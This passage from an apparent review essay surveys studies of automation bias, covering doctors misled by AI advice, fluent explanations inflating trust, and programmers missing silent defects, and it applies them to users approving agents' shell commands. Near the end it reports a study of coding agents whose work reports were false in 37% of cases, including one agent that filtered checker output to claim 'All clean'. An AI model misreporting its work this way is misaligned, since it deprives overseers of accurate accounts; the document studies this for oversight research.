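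Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Doctors offered the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three where the advice was sound, the doctors offered flawed advice lost about 23 points on average on the other three. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

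The trial shows only that doctors remained vulnerable after training. It is sometimes taken as evidence that training does not work, but every doctor in it had taken the course. As Sánchez notes, without an untrained group it cannot show how much the course helped, if at all.

They also had good reason to consult the model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, in which doctors trained to use language models worked through similar cases. Those who could use a model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Sánchez reviews a trial elsewhere with less favorable results, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to work through with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those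 without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed good advice or prompted the model badly, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, so the problem is not specific to computers. This fits Skitka's written scenarios, in which people showed no general preference for the computer.

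*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a second trial, tested whether a two-part nudge could help doctors notice which advice to doubt. The researchers randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations alone or with the nudge. One part stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating, shown as a number and a red-to-green traffic light. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. Again, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

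The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is a real gain, though it could be very small. The nudge also helped more than Skitka's "Verify" label, probably because the traffic light changed with the case.

Qazi and colleagues present the nudge as a way to preserve clinical judgment. It may do that if a red light makes a doctor stop and think. But the doctor may simply trust the light, in which case a second computer has corrected the first without the doctor judging anything. The result fits both explanations, though they predict different outcomes when the light is wrong. The difference may not matter to a patient as long as the lights are good. It matters a great deal for people who could not have judged the recommendation themselves, because they can benefit only by trusting the light.

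### In a working clinic

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for automation bias in a trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with one to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations with these patients averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 for patients who had not used the chatbot.

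Tao and colleagues reasoned that if doctors simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes should look different from notes on other patients. They trained a program to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did about as well as guessing. The doctors also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in both groups. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

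The study is weak evidence that doctors adopt a chatbot's diagnoses. The doctors read the reports on the patient's phone, an arrangement Tao and colleagues chose to prevent copying into the notes, so the chatbot's wording was unlikely to appear there. If a doctor adopted a diagnosis they would have reached alone, the notes would not show it. The doctors' diagnoses matched the chatbot's in 66.7% of the cases examined and rarely contradicted them, and most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. Of the 72 specialists who called the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions, which suggests that they used them somehow. Above all, nobody planted errors in the reports, so the high rate of agreement, like a 97% approval rate for commands, is little evidence of what the doctors would do with wrong advice.

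Still, the trial is a useful counterweight to the laboratory studies because the specialist talked to the patient right after reading the report, and that conversation could expose a wrong diagnosis. In the laboratory, doctors given a wrong BI-RADS category could check it only against the image it came with.

The computer also errs more often in these experiments than it would in a hospital. It was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms in one experiment and in half of the diagnostic cases in another, and no hospital would keep such a system. Rarer errors harm fewer patients, so laboratory studies may overstate how often doctors go wrong. But they may also understate how likely doctors are to miss any given error, because people who see an error every few minutes have a chance to become suspicious. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate automation made its rare failures harder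 to catch.

The best clinical results are reassuring about overall outcomes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers that the AI failed to flag, more cancers should have surfaced between screenings, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Readers in the eye-tracking study missed many of the cancers that their tool missed, but women can still be better off if the tool misses few.

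Even experienced doctors may lose skill while they rely on AI. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists at centers that had introduced AI for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop, but it is also what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about lost practice.

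### Below the least experienced reader

Expertise reduced errors in most of these studies but rarely eliminated them. Fifteen years of practice raised radiologists' accuracy from about 20% to about 45% when the advice was wrong. An experienced system administrator reviewing an agent's commands probably has a similar advantage over a junior colleague but will still approve some bad ones. The advantage is likely to be greatest when a command plainly contradicts its description, as the written cancer reports contradicted the risk estimates, and smallest when the description leaves something out.

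A user who cannot read shell commands has less to go on than anyone in these studies. The junior residents went against the computer's advice and chose the right next step in almost half of their cases. Even the medical students, working without alerts, caught about half of the dangerous medicines. A beginner can turn to the manual, but the medical students had a better reference one click away, on a subject they had studied for years. Most who opened it still followed the false alert.

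A twenty-hour course on the weaknesses of language models would not close this gap, because it would not teach anyone to read commands. A warning that changes with the command, like the traffic light, could help the beginner more if it is usually right. The beginner would then rely on the warning as they do on the description, without being able to check either.

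## Experiments on how well-written AI answers raise trust

The AI-written description above a command usually reads clearly whether or not the command is safe, and a user who cannot read the command has little else to judge it by. Most experiments on how such prose persuades people have used factual and exam questions, and they help explain why a clear description can convince users who cannot check it.

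### Why clear text seems true

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information, and psychologists have found that people use it as a cue to whether a statement is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarize this research in *Beyond "Made with AI"* and suggest why the cue used to be useful. Clear, expert-sounding prose once took education and editing, so it was some evidence that the writer knew the subject. Language models easily produce the same prose whether or not the content is right, so readers who still rely on fluency will trust it too much.

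At a permission prompt, the description "Delete old logs" is much easier to read than the `find` command below it. If users treat ease of reading as evidence that a text is true, they will base their belief about the command mostly on the description.

An explanation may also persuade because it suggests that someone has checked the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological studies in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content. Trusting explanations is also a sensible habit, at least with people, because someone who can give reasons has usually thought about the question.

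A typical AI answer is long, reads smoothly, gives reasons and sounds confident. An experiment can show which of these traits raises trust only if it changes one and keeps the others the same, and few do this cleanly.

### Style

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 81 people rated short texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate, and the researchers had invented the others, with details such as a "Hua Dynasty", to match the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. When the texts had no label, the invented ones averaged 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a gap that chance could easily produce. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

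Zhang and colleagues think people relied on fluency, but the experiment cannot show that fluency raised the ratings, because all the texts were fluent. The researchers excluded experts on the topics, and the remaining participants might have done just as badly with clumsily written texts.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) had participants read a hedged and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after AI models had passed the text along about a hundred times. Participants found the AI-processed versions of both texts more credible, but there was no clear effect on what they intended to do. The processing also made hedged language more assertive, so style and tone changed together, and a hundred rounds may have altered the content as well.

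Other evidence is more indirect. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two AI answers they trusted more, when one was better grounded or more complete. The workers chose the better answer in only 84 of 300 comparisons, and their comments often praised the weaker answer for being clearer or more practical. The study did not vary clarity, though, so the evidence that clarity affected trust comes only from these comments. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. When the answers were wrong, people agreed more with the warm chatbot, even though they had fact-checking tools.

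In a review of medical AI, Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Experiments outside medicine come closer, but none took the obvious approach of presenting the same answers, some right and some wrong, in both smooth and clumsy versions. Fluent, assured language is therefore the most familiar explanation for why people believe AI answers, but one of the least tested. The same explanation may apply to AI-written code, which can look right too, as the next section describes.

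### Length and tone

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to estimate how likely language models' answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. Most participants were not experts on the topics. The researchers varied the length and tone of the answers separately.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models gave by default. To measure how well people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The participants scored about 0.59, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On the bell-curve assumptions behind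 d′, the two measures are related by

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. The participants' d′ was therefore about 0.3 and the models' about 1. The explanations did not pass on much of what the models could have revealed about their own reliability.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (24 to 34 words) or no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each kind came in three tones: sure, somewhat sure and not sure.

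People were most confident when they read long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with a single sentence. Long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence, a difference too small to matter. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

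In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people judged answers more accurately with longer written explanations than with shorter ones, but less accurately with longer spoken ones. Some of the explanations were extracts, which may have contained more real evidence than a model's defense of its own answer.

Tone had a strong effect in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Readers' confidence in the answers rose as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", for every model and type of question. The single-sentence versions differed only in these words, but the longer unsure explanations also gave reasons for doubt. Because the statistical comparison pools all lengths, it does not isolate the effect of the wording. The result still agrees with earlier research, cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which found that confident wording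 raises trust even in wrong answers.

Tone could be useful if it matched the model's accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Doubting an answer does not tell people the right one, and when they departed from the model's answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A permission prompt is easier to handle in this respect, because a user who suspects a problem can refuse the command without knowing the correct one.

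It is hard to hedge only the AI messages that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters put hedged wording on every wrong AI message and no others. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, and they accepted right messages about as often as before. But when the system's own uncertainty determined which messages were hedged, the hedges appeared on 29 wrong messages and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong messages fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance, and people also seemed to accept fewer right messages.

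### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and math questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of those. Participants mentioned explanations, sources and contradictions as reasons for relying on ChatGPT or not, so Kim and colleagues tested all three in a larger experiment.

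In that experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The questions were difficult, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right on four of the eight, but the participants did not know this. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Kim and colleagues got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct.

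| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average over right and wrong answers, which were equally common.)

In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

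Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated the justification for explained answers 5.52 out of 7 when the answers were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 28% of participants wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, compared with 65% when it didn't. Some participants treated a missing explanation as a warning, and one wrote that it made the answer "too hard to trust".

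However, explanations did not make people less accurate overall. They raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong, so on these figures they improve average accuracy for any system that is right more than about 30% of the time, which is a very low bar. The loss falls on the people who get wrong answers, and it matters most when a single wrong answer can do serious harm, as with a command.

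Sources were the only addition that lowered agreement with wrong answers and raised it with right ones, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Clicking may have helped, or more careful people may have been more likely to click. Nearly two-thirds of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Similarly, many medical students opened the drug reference and still followed the false alert.

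Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Visible contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but most people still missed or ignored one that a rough division would reveal. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so other differences between the questions could explain some of the gap.

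In a smaller experiment, reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### People who cannot solve the problem

Most participants in these studies knew little about the questions, but some knew more than others. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high school graduates judge a model's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they could not solve it are the closest match to a user who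 cannot read a shell command.

Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One saw the full reasoning trace, which is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers.
- One saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial products show.
- One saw an argument that the answer was correct, written by a model that the researchers had told to defend it.
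- One saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments, all problems | Correct judgments, "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
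| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 56.7% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not quite support this, because people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their d′, calculated from the first two columns, was about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for two-sided arguments, 0.44 for the argument in favor, 0.39 for the summary and 0.16 for the answer alone. The trace therefore informed people about as well as the two-sided arguments did. The two-sided arguments also made people less willing to accept answers, which is an advantage where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

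The results are less encouraging for people who could not solve the problem. With only the answer, they did no better than chance. Adding the argument in favor barely helped. They were right 51.2% of the time, and 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 54.3% when they saw no argument. Palod and colleagues call this the false trust rate. The other three kinds of text raised accuracy to between 56.7% and 58.9%. The full trace did slightly better than the arguments for and against, although Palod and colleagues recommend the latter for such users.

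All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgments, so its overall accuracy has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The margin is wider for people who could not solve the problem, because those figures are based on fewer judgments. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. The low score for the one-sided argument in particular could be partly due to chance.

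The ratings of helpfulness fit the idea that people mistake ease of reading for quality. People called the argument in favor helpful for understanding the AI's reasoning in 83% of cases, more than any other text, and the full trace in only 56.5%. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. Yet they judged correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Confusing traces apparently came with wrong answers fairly often, which would make ease of reading a useful cue in the raw traces. A tidy summary, or an argument written afterwards by another model, could remove that cue.

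### When explanations made no difference

Not every experiment finds that explanations raise trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and chose for each one whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the system's degree of certainty. A control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score. The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used the verdict, their confidence or their trust, although people rated them more helpful than the control sentence.

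The most likely reason is that participants could read the evidence themselves. They could open two documents with evidence on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. Only three people opened none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never followed a link. The fact-checking study may also have been too small to detect an effect. It had enough participants to detect a medium-sized difference, but the effect of explanations on wrong answers in Kim's experiment was only a few points.

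Evidence can also raise confidence, sometimes more than explanations do. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking claims were more confident with retrieved passages than with a model's explanations, whether their judgments were right or wrong. The sources in Kim's results differed from explanations in that they came from outside the model, which gave readers a chance to find out that the answer was wrong.

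### The agent describes its own command

None of these experiments showed people a shell command, so applying their results to permission prompts takes some inference. The main parallel is with the explanations that a model wrote to defend an answer already chosen. An agent writes the command and usually its description too. The description is based on what the agent intends to do, so if the agent is mistaken about what the command does, the description will be wrong as well.

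How much a description should reassure a user depends on whether the agent would have written something different above a dangerous command. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds of danger after reading = odds of danger before × P(description | dangerous command) / P(description | safe command)

Suppose an agent puts `-delete` in the wrong place in one of every hundred commands for clearing old logs, and writes "Delete old logs" above all of them. Because the description is the same for safe and dangerous commands, the odds of danger are 1 to 99 both before and after the user reads it, however clear it is. Writing "Delete every file in this folder" above the bad version would be informative, but an agent that knew the command did this would probably not have proposed it. So descriptions can reveal dangers that the agent knows about and reports, but not those that come from its own misunderstanding.

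A short description of a command, such as "Delete old logs", is still useful for judging whether the command fits the task. Someone who asked only for a change of font can see that something is wrong, and someone who needs the logs for an audit can refuse. A beginner can do this as well as an expert. The problem arises when users also rely on the description to decide what the command will do, because judging that takes knowledge a beginner lacks.

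Better writing by the agent would probably not solve this. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a longer description would make users more confident without making them better at spotting bad commands. Hedging would help only if the agent hedged when it was likely to be wrong, and an agent that has the rule about `-delete` wrong may state it confidently. The study by Palod and colleagues gives some support for listing possible dangers beside the command's purpose. But a model can nearly always produce a possible danger, as it did in that study even for correct answers, and a list of dangers on every prompt could become as easy to ignore as the "Verify" label in Skitka's simulator.

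Information about the quality of the answer has helped more. When Łajewska and Balog added truthful notes on whether each answer had traceable sources or left out parts of the topic, people chose the better answer in 165 of 300 comparisons instead of 84. When Zhang and colleagues added a panel showing how many of a text's claims had support, people rated accurate texts 8.08 and invented ones 3.93. In both experiments, the researchers made sure the information was correct. When Zhang and colleagues tested an automatic version of their score on 200 AI answers, its AUC for picking out the false ones was 0.535, barely better than guessing. People who rely on such a panel because they can't judge the text themselves would be unable to tell when the score was wrong.

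The GNU manual suggests a trial run of `find` with `-print`, which gives the user information from outside the agent. If `-print` is in the same wrong place as `-delete` was, the list of files will include the photograph, and a beginner who reads the list can recognize it without understanding shell syntax. Many commands, including `cargo build`, have no such trial run, which is one reason some newer approval screens show events recorded while a command runs.

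## Thirty-six programmers and code that looked right

Unlike most shell commands, code can usually be tried out before anybody depends on it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how well people do this when an agent writes the code (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). They interviewed 12 people about their habits, then had 36 others work with an agent whose code was sometimes wrong.

### What twelve users remembered

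The interviewees were students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. They said they checked its work less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, or after it had done well for a while. Several kept prompting and approving, checking only whether the result worked. One said that in this state "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". Another would try a few functions and move on without reading the code.

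Some interviewees consciously chose to skip checking, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they hadn't checked. One realized it after finding that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

Interviews can only collect the lapses that people eventually noticed. To count the others, Dissanayake and colleagues had to plant errors.

### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

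All 36 participants in the experiment knew basic Python. By their own rating, six were beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each completed six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or working out what each member of a club owed. They read the requirements and asked the agent to write the code, which had to pass automatic tests before they could submit it. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told that the tests covered only basic functionality.

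The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. Its code for another had a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. Its code for the remaining task had an error that made the tests fail, and a comment pointed out that error. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%).

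Some of the improvement probably came from participants learning that the experiment contained traps, as one of them said after seeing the first results. The agent was also unusually unreliable, and half of the code that passed the tests at the first attempt was wrong. As with the doctors, such frequent errors may have made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

Silent defects also occur outside the laboratory. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents, most of which had passed automatic tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes, after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written ones. Many objections were about style, but in some cases the code did not solve the problem. The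 agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate is probably lower now.

### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows what it took to find a silent defect. The agent had to add up each member's charges, counting approved charges, ignoring cancelled ones and subtracting refunds. Its code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With invented amounts, three tests that a participant might have tried come out as follows:

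| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled one of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the third test exposes the error. The second is a sensible test of a real requirement, but not the one the code gets wrong. Someone who ran the third test would still have to notice that $50 was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

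Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing task, the easiest of the six. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest, in which the agent's code merged overlapping classes in the same room but also merged back-to-back ones, such as a class ending at ten and another starting at ten. To find this bug, a participant had to think of testing two classes where one started exactly when the other ended.

Across all six tasks, participants handed over 43 solutions with the silent defect still in them. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking had got in each case:

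| How the checking ended | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

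In 37 of the 43 cases, participants had done more than the study required. The most common failure was running a check that would have given the same result whether the code was right or wrong. Such a check is no evidence either way, however often someone repeats it, and neither is an agent's description of a command it has misunderstood. Asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for is also a check of this kind.

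It is less clear why people stopped at general checks. One participant accepted code after understanding the expected output but not all of the implementation, and so could not fully judge it. Another put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, which is reasonable in a laboratory. The counts do not distinguish between these reasons. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most with years of experience, who took the same shortcut by using test results as a stand-in for the correctness of an agent's code.

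The five participants who had evidence of the defect but did not recognize it resemble the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in. This mistake became rarer with practice. In the first round, participants recognized the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had produced evidence of it, and in the second round in 19 of 20. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of tasks), so they improved by running better checks and reading the results better.

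### Feeling careful

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defective solutions (79%). Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second, even though participants had seen their earlier results by then.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and this rating was more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. The rating is useful only for comparisons within one person, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others did. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

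The time participants spent was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had caught a silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, which Dissanayake and colleagues did not separate out.

An experiment without any repairs suggests that finding an error takes longer by itself. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. The programmers only had to say whether the assertion was right. They spent 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 on the wrong ones they accepted. That is about a quarter longer, whereas participants in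 the other experiment, who also had to repair the code, took nearly twice as long.

The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English, but comments did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers did worse than with a complete comment, and slightly worse than with no comment, though the latter difference could be chance. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99). The comment "Delete old logs" above the misordered `find` line is incomplete in a similar way.

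People's confidence in their checks of AI-written code may not depend on how they checked it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of evaluating such code. More than half (52.8%) described running it, and 3% mentioned automated tests. Their confidence in the evaluation was more closely linked to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have managed without it than to their method of evaluation, which had no reliable link to confidence.

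Making errors easier to find does not necessarily help with this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new display for reviewing a web agent's work, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With only 12 people, this is weak evidence, but it is worrying for anyone designing an approval screen.

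An outside observer would also have had trouble telling careful participants from careless ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the defects that people fixed from those they left. One of the clearer signs was time spent without typing, which made up 62% of the time on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they did not. They were presumably reading or thinking during these pauses.

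### Skill with code and skill with agents

Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. People who often delegated long tasks to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its errors than people who rarely did. This fits the doctors' results, where knowledge of the subject protected people better than anything else.

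The groups were small, however. The six beginners fixed two defects in total, and the seven advanced programmers fixed eight. Kaufman and colleagues, with more participants, found no sign that programming experience improved accuracy. The two results may not conflict, because most of their participants had at least a year's experience and judging an assertion is an unusual task even for professionals. Even the advanced programmers left more than 40% of the silent defects in place.

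### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not make participants more careful afterwards, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects when no visible failure had come earlier in the round, and 40% when one had.

Timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent had written one correct solution in between. A failure seems to make people vigilant for about one task, and a single success seems enough to end that vigilance.

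Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, and the evidence is weak. The 24 tasks came from only 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, so one inattentive person can count twice. Even if all the tasks had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 11 would run from almost 0% to 41%. The two groups also had mostly different tasks, and the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for difficulty, but that adjustment relied on about 12 people per task.

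The published counts do not quite add up either. Participants fixed 28 silent defects, and the percentages imply that 14 of these fixes came after a visible failure, but the published counts of 12 and 1 total only 13. If the missing fix belongs with the eleven, the 9% becomes 18%.

The 9% figure is also oddly low. If vigilance simply wore off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39%, the rate for those who had seen no failure in that round. A drop to 9% would mean that one success after a failure leaves people more careless than they were at the start. That is possible, but chance seems a likelier explanation for at least part of the drop.

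*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) gives the idea some independent support. In the experiment, 40 people sat in a simulated self-driving car and could watch videos while it drove. On one drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers looked at the road more when this happened and went back to the videos as soon as the car drove properly again. Their trust took longer to return, but it recovered fully.

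In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail at the start were still less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the end. The results may differ because a failed test and a comment had pointed out the error in the coding study. Participants could have concluded that the tests would catch the next error too, but nobody has tested this.

If the effect is as short-lived as it looks, it would do little for someone answering permission prompts, because many harmless commands usually come between dangerous ones, and the user may become less careful over the session anyway.

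### When no error message appears

A passed test reassured participants more than it should have, and a command that finishes without an error message can do the same. A program prints an error when it cannot carry out its instructions. The misordered `find` line carries out its instructions when it deletes the wrong files, so it prints nothing, just like the correct one.

Trying a command out first helps only if the trial can reveal the error. If a user runs the misordered line in a practice folder that contains only old logs, it empties the folder, just as the correct line would, and the user learns nothing. The difference appears only if the folder also contains something that should survive, such as a photograph, which serves the same purpose as the refund in the billing task. To include one, the user has to know what the command should leave alone, and a beginner may know that as well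 as an expert. On the real folder, the user discovers the error only after the photograph is gone, whereas participants in the coding study could still repair the code after finding the defect.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found the same false reassurance in real sessions. They examined 435 reports in which agents told users what they had done, and 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records did not support. Often the commands behind these claims had run successfully. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its change without error and reported "Done", but it had sent the change to the wrong copy of the project. Another ran a code checker, kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

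In a third case, a user complained that a database was missing its tables. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every statement it was supposed to run, because each block of statements began with a comment. When the user restarted the server, the same missing-table errors appeared. The user had to challenge the agent before it re-examined the routine and found the cause.

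## One dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

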